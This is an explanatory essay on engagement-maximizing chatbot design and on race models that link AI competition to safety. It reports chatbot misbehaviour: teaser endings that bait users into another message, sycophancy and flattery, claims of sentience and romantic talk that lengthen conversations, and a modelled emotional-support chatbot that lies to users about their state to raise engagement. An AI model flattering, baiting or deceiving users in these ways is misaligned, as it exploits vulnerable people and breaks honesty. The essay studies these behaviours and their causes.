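# Engagement-maximizing design in AI products and what it shows about why AI companies race

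## What is engagement-maximizing design, and what does it have to do with the AI race?

Engagement-maximizing design is the practice of shaping a product so that people use it more often, for longer or more intensely. Critics of social media made the idea familiar, and it now comes up in arguments about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also comes up in a larger argument about why AI companies compete so hard and whether that competition leaves room for safety.

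A user might ask a chatbot about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut with a 1970s look. One answer might simply explain the cut and list what to tell the stylist. Another might give the same advice but open by praising the user's taste and close by hinting at something more the user could learn by sending another message. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a real ChatGPT answer about wolf cuts, posted by a Reddit user in March 2026, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without naming the mistake. OpenAI soon updated the model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and promised in the release notes that fewer answers would end with phrases such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Some Reddit users who complained said they had stopped using ChatGPT, so a line that seems designed to keep users can also drive them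 away.

### Measuring use

*Engagement* means how often, how long or how intensely people use a product. Companies choose their own measures of it. For a shopping assistant, *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) uses the average number of exchanges a shopper had with the AI in one session. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about data, defines seven-day retention as the share of eligible users who return exactly seven days after their first active date, so someone who returns on the sixth and eighth days but not the seventh does not count. *Daily active users* are the people who use a product on a given day. OpenAI more often cites its weekly figure, which is 1.2 billion according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned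 IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

Retention and time spent can move in opposite directions. A person who gets a ten-second answer every morning adds a lot to retention but almost nothing to time spent. Someone who talks to a chatbot through one night adds hours to time spent, but almost nothing to retention if they never open it again.

### How companies make and test a chatbot

To build a chatbot, a company first trains a model on a large amount of text, mostly by having it predict the next word. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge, but it tends to continue a person's text when they wanted a reply. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses.

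Developers then train the model with *reward signals*, which are scores for its responses. The model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored higher. For arithmetic, the grader can compare the answer with a known result. Tone and helpfulness have no known result to compare against, so the grader may be a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. To judge these qualities, companies can also use *user signals*, data on users' behavior such as thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers and return visits.

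Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company may run an *A/B test*, giving two versions to different users and comparing what they do. In 2025, after withdrawing an update to its model GPT-4o for excessive flattery, OpenAI described its process. It gives a model that looks like an improvement and has gone through safety checks to a small number of users, then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test has an advantage over a before-and-after comparison because both groups use the product during the same weeks. *Sports Agent* made a before-and-after comparison of July 2026 with October 2026 and found seven-day retention at 2.39 times the earlier level. That increase may be due to the improved software or to the sporting calendar.

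### Charm and capability

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when this is unwarranted. Praising a good essay or agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) defines it similarly, as "conforming to user beliefs regardless of factual accuracy or ethical soundness".

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has measured sycophancy with an automatic classifier. In a 2026 passage that Willison quotes, the company says the classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. The rate was well above that average in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

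*Capability* is how well a model performs difficult tasks such as reasoning, science and coding. There is some evidence that flattery fades as capability grows. *Measuring Sycophancy* tested 17 models in conversations where the user kept pressing a view, and recorded how soon and how often each model gave way. Larger models and models with reasoning training resisted better. But alignment tuning, the part of post-training that aims to make a model helpful and harmless, made models more sycophantic.

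Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got less reassuring results from a broader test, *EUDAIMONIA*. They wrote a design code for chatbots with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, then checked 26 models against it on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. The code rules out, among other things, unsolicited praise, deference to mistaken users and claims to have human experiences. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, broke the code in 13.8% of checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 does better than Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks, yet broke the code in 28.6%. Giving models more time to reason before they answered did not lower the rate of violations.

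The percentages overstate how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. The ranking of models is more informative, and it follows capability only loosely. A developer can therefore work on or neglect a chatbot's charm, meaning whatever makes people like its company, separately from its capability.

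### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, and usage-based APIs, which let other companies call a model from their own software and pay for the amount they use. Each gives OpenAI a different reason to care about engagement.

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. An extra hour of conversation uses computing power without bringing in more revenue, but a subscriber who leaves stops paying, so subscriptions make retention much more valuable to the company than time spent. Most users pay nothing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are paying subscribers, or about one in twelve.

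Advertising gives an AI company a financial reason to want more visits, because each one is another chance to show an ad. ChatGPT's ad revenue is small but growing fast. OpenAI's finance chief put it at a rate of $2 billion a year before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is between 4% and 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which Constantin puts at about $50 billion a year at the end of November.

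Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reports that business customers bring in more revenue than consumers do. A firm that wants software to reconcile its accounts has little use for flattery, but its employees' preferences among assistants may well influence what it buys.

A *companion app* is a product whose main offer is an ongoing relationship with an AI character. Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares both with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in conversations with vulnerable users. In response to a user's inner distress, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, while Replika asked questions and engaged with the user relationally. Companion app companies sell the conversation itself, so it is harder to distinguish serving the user from prolonging the conversation than it is with a tool.

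### Three reasons people come back

Retention figures don't distinguish satisfied customers from dependent ones. Much of the argument about engagement goes wrong because people fail to distinguish between products that are useful, products that a company has tuned to increase return visits, and products that exploit a weakness of their users.

A useful product brings people back without any special effort to make them return, and OpenAI claims this is true of ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also wrote that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People also return to slot machines, so returning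 is weaker evidence of usefulness than the post suggests.

Developers tune a product for engagement by changing it, checking the usage numbers, and keeping the changes that raise them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports doing this with a social chatbot over 15 development cycles in 15 months. Engagement rose, and the model also got better at following instructions, with 78% fewer violations, so tuning for engagement doesn't have to make a product worse. The shopping assistant is a more ambiguous case. Its developers wanted more engagement, and conversations got longer when it asked shoppers what they were looking for before recommending anything. But conversation length alone doesn't show whether shoppers got better recommendations or just took longer to find what they wanted.

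The extra use becomes exploitative when it comes from something like loneliness, distress or a weakening grip on reality, and works against the person's interests. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for "dark patterns" (designs that steer people against their own interests), tests for this with messages from users who say they have nobody to talk to and need a friend. It scores this separately from sycophancy, which it tests with messages defending claims such as that the Earth is flat.

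*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had long and frequent chatbot conversations, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and a person already attached to a chatbot would probably both declare love and keep writing. But a company that selected chatbot versions by conversation length alone could favor versions that express romantic interest or claim sentience, without anybody having looked at those messages.

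Huang and colleagues draw a workable boundary in their code, which prohibits "engagement hooks", or tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". An informed adult can waive the code's defaults, for instance by asking for role-play. On this view, long conversations are a problem only if the user didn't want them. But the boundary doesn't sort features neatly. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation saves a patient from describing an illness twice, but it also makes switching to a rival harder and can strengthen a lonely user's belief that somebody is there.

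### Why charm is a puzzle

The "AI race" is the competition among developers to build ever more powerful systems. Formal models often describe it as a contest to be first, in which each developer can trade safety for speed. Such a contest does not by itself explain why companies work on making their chatbots likable, since their engineers could spend that time making them more powerful. According to TechRadar's summary of his remark, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that ChatGPT's real appeal is its personality, not its intelligence. Writers who explain the race by profit, or by the need to turn invested money into more money, would expect companies to make chatbots charming, because people pay for products they enjoy and see more advertisements in products they open often. Defenders of the contest model can answer that building the strongest AI is extremely expensive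 and that a popular chatbot helps pay for it.

A model can also become sycophantic without anyone deciding that it should, if people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them and developers train on those ratings. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its maker's motives. The company's decisions are better evidence, especially a decision to keep a behavior after learning its effects.

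The companies' own descriptions of their business don't show whether they race mainly for profit or to be first. OpenAI attributes the growth in its daily and weekly users to a "flywheel across compute, frontier research, products, and monetization", in which research improves products and products pay for research. According to Constantin, who cites Bloomberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff in a December 2026 memo to put revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which suggests a pursuit of profit. But 凤凰网, also citing Bloomberg, adds that OpenAI expects frontier general reasoning models to be the most important basis of its revenue over the next two years. As long as the strongest model also sells best, a company that wants money will do many of the same things as one that wants to be first.

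To tell whether a company is pursuing capability or profit, we need evidence from cases where the two aims would lead it to act differently. For example, if a feature raises use but adds nothing to capability and brings in too little to fund research, a company racing for capability should drop it, while a company seeking profit should keep it as long as it earns anything. If profit explains why AI products are charming, they should be more so where income depends on habit, as with advertising and companion apps, than where businesses pay for finished work. Other useful evidence is how companies spend the money from popular products, and how they divide computing power when a consumer feature and a training run both need it. A companion app from a firm that does not build frontier models can show what the market rewards, but not why other firms race to build those models.

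Public promises deserve less weight. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company could have good reasons to publish that sentence whether its motive was user benefit or revenue. Stronger evidence would be a record of the versions OpenAI rejected after A/B tests showed that they brought users back more often.

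## What does each explanation of the race predict about AI products?

People usually explain the race between AI companies in one of three ways. A *race-to-capability model* treats it as a contest to be first. A *capital-accumulation account* attributes it to the pressure to make invested money grow. In a *coordination-failure account*, often called "Moloch", rivals each act sensibly but together reach an outcome none of them wants. All three predict a race, but they differ in what they predict about the products companies sell along the way. The best-known formal model does not include products.

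### A race without customers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later writers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

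Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. They explain this only briefly, but it follows from the payoffs, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out in full.

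If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *D*, because it must offset its lower capability with more risk. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to the runner-up, while staying in second place is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. Since winning is worth *s* to the leader, it chooses the highest safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is *D*/*e*.

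With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's payoff is 0.2 if it stays second (half of 0.4) and slightly less than 0.2 if it overtakes, so it doesn't overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and its payoff would be higher than the 0.25 it would get for coming second.

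The lead matters so much because only a lead lets a team be careful and still win. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of disaster of 67% if both teams know both capabilities. The risk is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability, because neither can then see that the other is close behind. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with full knowledge from 67% to 42%.

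In this model, the teams release no products before the race ends, and every payoff comes from the finished AI. A team that hired people to make its assistant warmer would gain nothing, because warmth affects neither capability nor safety.

Armstrong and colleagues built the model to study precautions and left out customers, along with much else, so it doesn't quite predict that chatbots will be charmless. The charm of real chatbots counts against the model only if someone offers the model as a full account of what AI companies want. The reply that a popular chatbot helps pay for research also fits the model, since Bova and colleagues take capability to reflect a firm's "talent, money, and other resources".

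The model also suggests remedies unrelated to products. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives part of the prize to good causes. If the winner pledged half of it to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success, the runner-up would lose only half as much by coming second. In the example above, this would in effect cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas a ban on flattery would leave safety at 0.4.

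### Adding income to the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can earn income before the finish. In each of many rounds, two developers share the income from "intermediate AI products" in proportion to their speed, and whoever completes the last round first also takes a large prize. Each developer chooses only whether to develop safely or unsafely. Safe development costs money and is slower, but unsafe development risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned.

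In their main example, the products bring in 4 per round and an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If nobody catches it cutting corners, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round, while its safe rival earns 1.6 and pays 1 of that for precautions. The prize is 10,000, which works out to 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, so product income matters little. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and nearly all the income comes from products.

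The length of the race changes how developers behave. When Han and colleagues set the chance of a setback at 60%, corner-cutters took over the short race, but careful developers did better in the long one. A slow developer gets none of the prize but still gets part of each round's income, so steady income makes it easier to be careful. In the short race, when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off being careful, yet they drift toward cutting corners.

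Product income therefore affects safety in this model, but product design still doesn't, because sales depend on a developer's speed. A slower developer can't win customers by making its AI more enjoyable to talk to, and no developer can choose to spend a round improving its product instead of racing.

The race models from 2026 are more detailed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to maximum speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

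When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. When the danger is high, firms that care only about profit slow down to let safety catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that speeds up again can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

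In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms seek profit, but their profit depends only on the two firms' capabilities, so they have no reason to make a chatbot charming. A profit motive predicts charm only if customers pay more or stay longer because of it. This weakens any argument that moves directly from "chatbots flatter people" to "companies race for profit".

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the labs compete for "commercial leadership", which sounds closer to the business of selling chatbots. Each lab reserves 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Gan adjusts the model so that three competing labs each choose to spend half their computing power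 on capability research. They then reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes the 75% figure, taking it from a forecasting group's scenario, so the gap between the two outcomes is more informative than either figure.

In the racing case, customers get the remaining 45% of the computing power, but their payments don't count toward what the labs are trying to maximize. Although the model is about commercial leadership, it counts commercial gains only after the race. Gan points out that a lab free to choose how much computing power to use for safety would take it from customers, since serving them earns the lab nothing in the model. Gan also lists service revenue among the omissions that could change how fast labs go.

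Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes an even more extreme prize. The first player to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive tasks) gets nearly everything, and the second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. When a player compares deploying now with letting its rival go first, the harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the value of deploying but gives neither player a reason to wait, so there are more cases in which both rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

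Coming second in the chatbot market is clearly worth something. ChatGPT leads, but several rivals report hundreds of millions of users. Tan could fairly reply that the race is for a different, later technology. But then the chatbot market can't confirm the model either, and the model doesn't explain why the same companies work so hard on products in the meantime.

### Money that has to grow

The capital-accumulation account begins with Karl Marx, who distinguished two ways of using money in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). In the first, which he wrote as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity), a weaver sells linen and buys a Bible with the proceeds. This circuit ends when the weaver has the book. In the second, M–C–M′, a capitalist begins with money, buys commodities and sells the result for M′, the original sum plus an increase. This circuit has no natural end, because the larger sum is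 the starting point for the next round.

Marx thought competition forces capitalists to keep reinvesting. A manufacturer who stops will soon face rivals with better machines and lower costs, so owners have to expand their capital just to keep it. A kind owner would face the same pressure as a greedy one. Marx also held that the growth in capital comes from workers' unpaid labor. Most economists reject that claim, but the predictions about products don't depend on it.

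An AI company raises money from investors, spends it on chips, electricity and engineers' work, and sells access to the resulting model. Its aim is to end up with more money than it started with. It therefore has the same kind of reason to build a model that is better at mathematics as one that people can talk to at night, provided customers will pay for it.

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, added a reason for companies to want people's time even when they pay nothing. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argued that Google found it could use the data people left behind when they searched to predict what they would click on, and that advertisers would pay for these predictions. Companies then wanted more data, from more parts of life, and eventually found that the surest way to predict behavior is to influence it. On this view, a long conversation with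 a chatbot is valuable for its data whether or not the user pays for a subscription, and telling a chatbot about a breakup provides better data than searching for a florist.

Zuboff's argument fits a chatbot that carries advertising much better than one that charges a flat monthly fee. Developers can also use conversations to improve their models, so an outsider can't tell from the collection alone whether a company wants better advertising or a better model.

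Writers who applied Marx to AI before ChatGPT focused mostly on subjects other than engagement-maximizing design. *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, is chiefly about AI as a way to automate work and its possible future as a kind of infrastructure that all industries depend on. In *Platform Capitalism* (2017), the economist Nick Srnicek described companies that own the digital places where others meet and trade, and that have to keep expanding to collect data and hold off rivals. Some of these platforms live on advertising, but others rent out computing power, which doesn't require a product that charms its users.

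The philosopher Matthew Crawford came closest in that period to a direct statement about engagement. In a newspaper interview quoted in *First resort*, a blog post about the media business, he called capturing and holding people's attention "the centre of contemporary capitalism", though he was talking about distraction in general. All of these writers published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they could not use chatbots' charm as evidence. The argument that this charm supports the capital-accumulation account is a later application of their ideas, and it is only as strong as the link between a particular feature and somebody's income.

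Some recent models make that link explicit. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that gains whenever a user engages with it. Users don't know whether they are in a good or a bad state, and they engage only if a bad state seems likely enough. Suppose that 20 users in 100 are in a bad state, and that users engage only when they think a bad state is at least 50% likely. A chatbot that told them nothing would engage nobody, and one that always told the truth would engage 20. It could engage 40 by telling the truth to those 20 and falsely telling 20 of the other 80 that they are in a bad state. The bad news would be true for half of the users who heard it, which is just enough for all 40 to engage.

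*Sweet Little Lies* correctly points out that users are no worse off on average than if the chatbot had told them nothing, but this is a lenient comparison. On the same payoffs, a truthful chatbot would leave users 25% better off than the deceptive one does. The example also shows that a company would need only a little deception. The lie works only because the chatbot tells it occasionally, and the more skeptical users are, the more truthful the chatbot has to be.

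A company that wants money may also have reasons to treat people better. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a search engine that writes its own answers and decides whether to show ads to each non-paying user. Ads bring in money now, while an ad-free answer may persuade the user to subscribe later. When outside competition gets stronger, the company shows ads to a smaller share of its users, because they can more easily go elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) covers firms that pay a provider for access to its language model. The firms and the provider each set their safety investment purely to maximize profit, and more use of the model can raise safety-related costs as well as sales. In such a market, a profit-seeking company will pay for precautions if accidents cost it enough.

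### An outcome nobody wants

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the usual source for the coordination-failure account. Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for situations that everyone involved wants to change but no one can change alone.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. This gives the others a strong incentive to switch theirs off too, and eventually all the farms are back to earning nothing.

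Alexander generalizes from cases like this one. People competing for something discover that they can get more of it if they "throw some other value under the bus". Those who do so pull ahead until the rest follow. Everyone then ends up in roughly the same competitive position as before, but the other value is gone.

Competition for attention fits this pattern well, because people have limited free time. If one chatbot ends its answers with teasers and gains ten minutes of someone's evening, those minutes probably come partly from its rivals, which then have a reason to add teasers too. Once they all do, each may have about the same share of the evening as before, but with worse answers. Alexander comes close to this subject when he asks why Las Vegas exists, given that hardly any philosophy would recommend building it. Part of his answer is "a quirk in dopaminergic reward circuits". Batu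 El and James Zou borrowed the name Moloch for a 2025 paper on language models that compete for audiences. The linguistics blog Language Log discussed the paper in *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

Alexander's account predicts nothing about a product until someone specifies X, the thing companies are competing over, and X can be almost anything. If X is being first to powerful AI, the account becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race, which is itself a coordination failure. If X is profit, it overlaps with Marx, whose manufacturers also can't afford to stop, though Alexander lists capitalism as one example among many and thinks Moloch is broader. Without a specified X, the account fits charmless chatbots as well as charming ones.

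On the coordination-failure account, companies use teasers and flattery because their competitors do, so a company with no serious competitors should be able to stop. On the capital-accumulation account, such a company would still have investors who want a return, so it would keep any feature that earns money. The two accounts also differ on how companies would respond to a law against such features. If the features only move users from one company to another, all the companies lose by having them and should welcome a ban that binds everyone, as the fish farmers should welcome a rule about filters. If the features get people to spend more on chatbots overall, a ban would cost the whole industry money, and companies would probably fight it.

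Alexander himself describes things that slow the process down. One is that businesses win customers partly by giving them what they value, so competition doesn't automatically destroy what customers value. In the search engine case, more competition led to fewer ads, the reverse of what the fish farms would suggest. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume complete selfishness, and that the outcome would be much better if people were even 5% unselfish. For AI companies, this objection is reasonable when the sacrifice is small, since an executive who dislikes teasers may well give up a little growth to remove them. It is less reassuring if the sacrifice grows over time, as it would if users kept leaving for a more entertaining rival.

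### Ten units of effort

An invented example illustrates how much depends on where a company's money comes from. In it, a firm divides 10 units of effort between capability, charm and safety. The formulas below are as simple as possible, and the numbers are not estimates for any real company.

If the firm's only reward is a prize for finishing first, its payoff is capability multiplied by safety, because capability improves its chance of winning and safety improves its chance of surviving to enjoy the prize. It does best by putting 5 units into each, for a payoff of 25. It puts nothing into charm, because any units put there would have to come from capability or safety.

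If the firm depends on revenue from consumers, its payoff is capability × (charm + 2) × safety. The 2 means that some people would pay for a capable model with no charm. The best split is then 4 units for capability, 2 for charm and 4 for safety, with a payoff of 64. The old split would give only 50.

Businesses that buy finished work care less about charm, so for them the 2 might become a 5. The firm then goes back to spending nothing on charm, although it still works purely for revenue. If the firm instead sells to consumers but any harm falls on other people, safety no longer affects its income, so it spends nothing on safety.

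| What the firm's payoff depends on | Capability | Charm | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize for finishing first | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Revenue from consumers | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Revenue from businesses | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Revenue from consumers, with harm falling on others | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The firm that wants the prize and the firm that sells to businesses behave identically, so an observer could not tell which kind of firm had made a plain, capable business product. Consumer products are more informative, but even a firm that wanted only the prize would work on charm if a unit of effort on charm brought in enough money to buy more than one unit of capability. A formula can't settle whether AI companies use their revenue this way.

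The example also shows that a charming chatbot, taken alone, is poor evidence that its maker neglects safety. The last row has no safety spending because somebody else suffers the harm. A firm racing for the prize would also put all 10 units into capability if others bore the harm.

Real companies make this kind of choice with their computing power, although nobody reports a separate figure for charm. Gan (2026), in the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that, according to one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The lab is spending heavily on something it can't sell yet. This fits the race model, and it also fits Marx's circuit if the lab's next AI model will sell for more.

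### Where the explanations part

The capital-accumulation account predicts that a company will supply about as much flattery as its customers want, rather than ever more of it, and they may not want very much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving. Some first talked the decision over with an ordinary AI model, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones.

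They conclude that market forces are not pushing toward greater sycophancy. The evidence is good for advice on practical decisions. It is weaker for the users who matter most to the argument about exploitation, because people who take part in a study about investments are not looking for a friend, and the experiment didn't follow anyone for months. The ordinary model was also already fairly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do. Companies may have already found roughly the amount of flattery that customers like, as one would expect if they are trying to sell a product.

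The table lists what each account predicts. The predictions for the coordination-failure account are based on the assumption that the companies are competing for users' attention as well as for the strongest model.

| Question | Race to capability | Capital accumulation | Coordination failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will companies keep building stronger models? | Yes | Yes, while investors expect a return | Yes, while rivals do |
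| Will they work on charm? | Only if it helps them build stronger models | Yes, wherever it raises income | Yes, if rivals win users with it |
| Where will charm be strongest? | No clear prediction | In advertising-funded products and companion apps | Where users switch easily between rivals |
| Would a company without rivals keep features that prolong conversations? | No | Yes, if they pay | Probably not |
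| Would companies accept a ban on such features that bound everyone? | Yes, if it didn't slow research | Not if the features raise the whole industry's income | Yes |
| When will companies cut safety? | When a rival is close behind | When harm costs them little | When rivals gain by cutting it |

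## How does a usage metric end up shaping a model's behavior?

A company's motives can change a chatbot only through how the company trains the model and chooses which version to release. People's reactions shape the model in four main ways: raters compare answers, users click on answers, developers train on signs that a user will stay or return, and A/B tests decide which version ships. Raters' comparisons involve no usage data, yet they can produce much of the behavior that critics blame on engagement.

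### Raters who compare answers

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then grades the chatbot's answers during training. The training usually also penalizes the chatbot for behaving too differently from the model it started as. The raters are often paid contractors who may never use the product. But if they favor agreement even slightly, the reward model can learn that preference and training can strengthen it.

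In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in real data. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

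The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the person had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

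Raters and reward models also seem to give curt corrections low scores. On 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower almost half the time.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model began to repeat users' mistakes more often and to slant its feedback more often toward what the user wanted to hear.

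In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out why the effect can go either way. Under the usual objective, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly the developers optimize for reward. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before training, and every answer that agrees gets a reward 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the user. With a training strength of *β* = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. With *β* = 4, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections had the higher reward by the same margin, training at *β* = 2 would cut agreement to 14%. In this simplified case, the reward gap sets the direction of the change,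 and stronger training makes the change larger.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake higher than answers that correct it. For each factual question in which the user had made a mistake, they generated and scored 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

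How much raters prefer agreement also depends on who they are and what the company asks them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared three collections of human ratings. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote on answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

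The user was right in many of the comparisons where raters preferred agreement. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A company might therefore remove much of the pressure toward flattery by changing which raters it asks and how it asks them.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

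Preference training puts strong pressure on a model because the reward model can score as many answers as the developers like, on any subject. Only a modest and uneven part of that pressure favors flattery. It can arise without anyone intending it, and the people who cause it may never have seen a usage figure.

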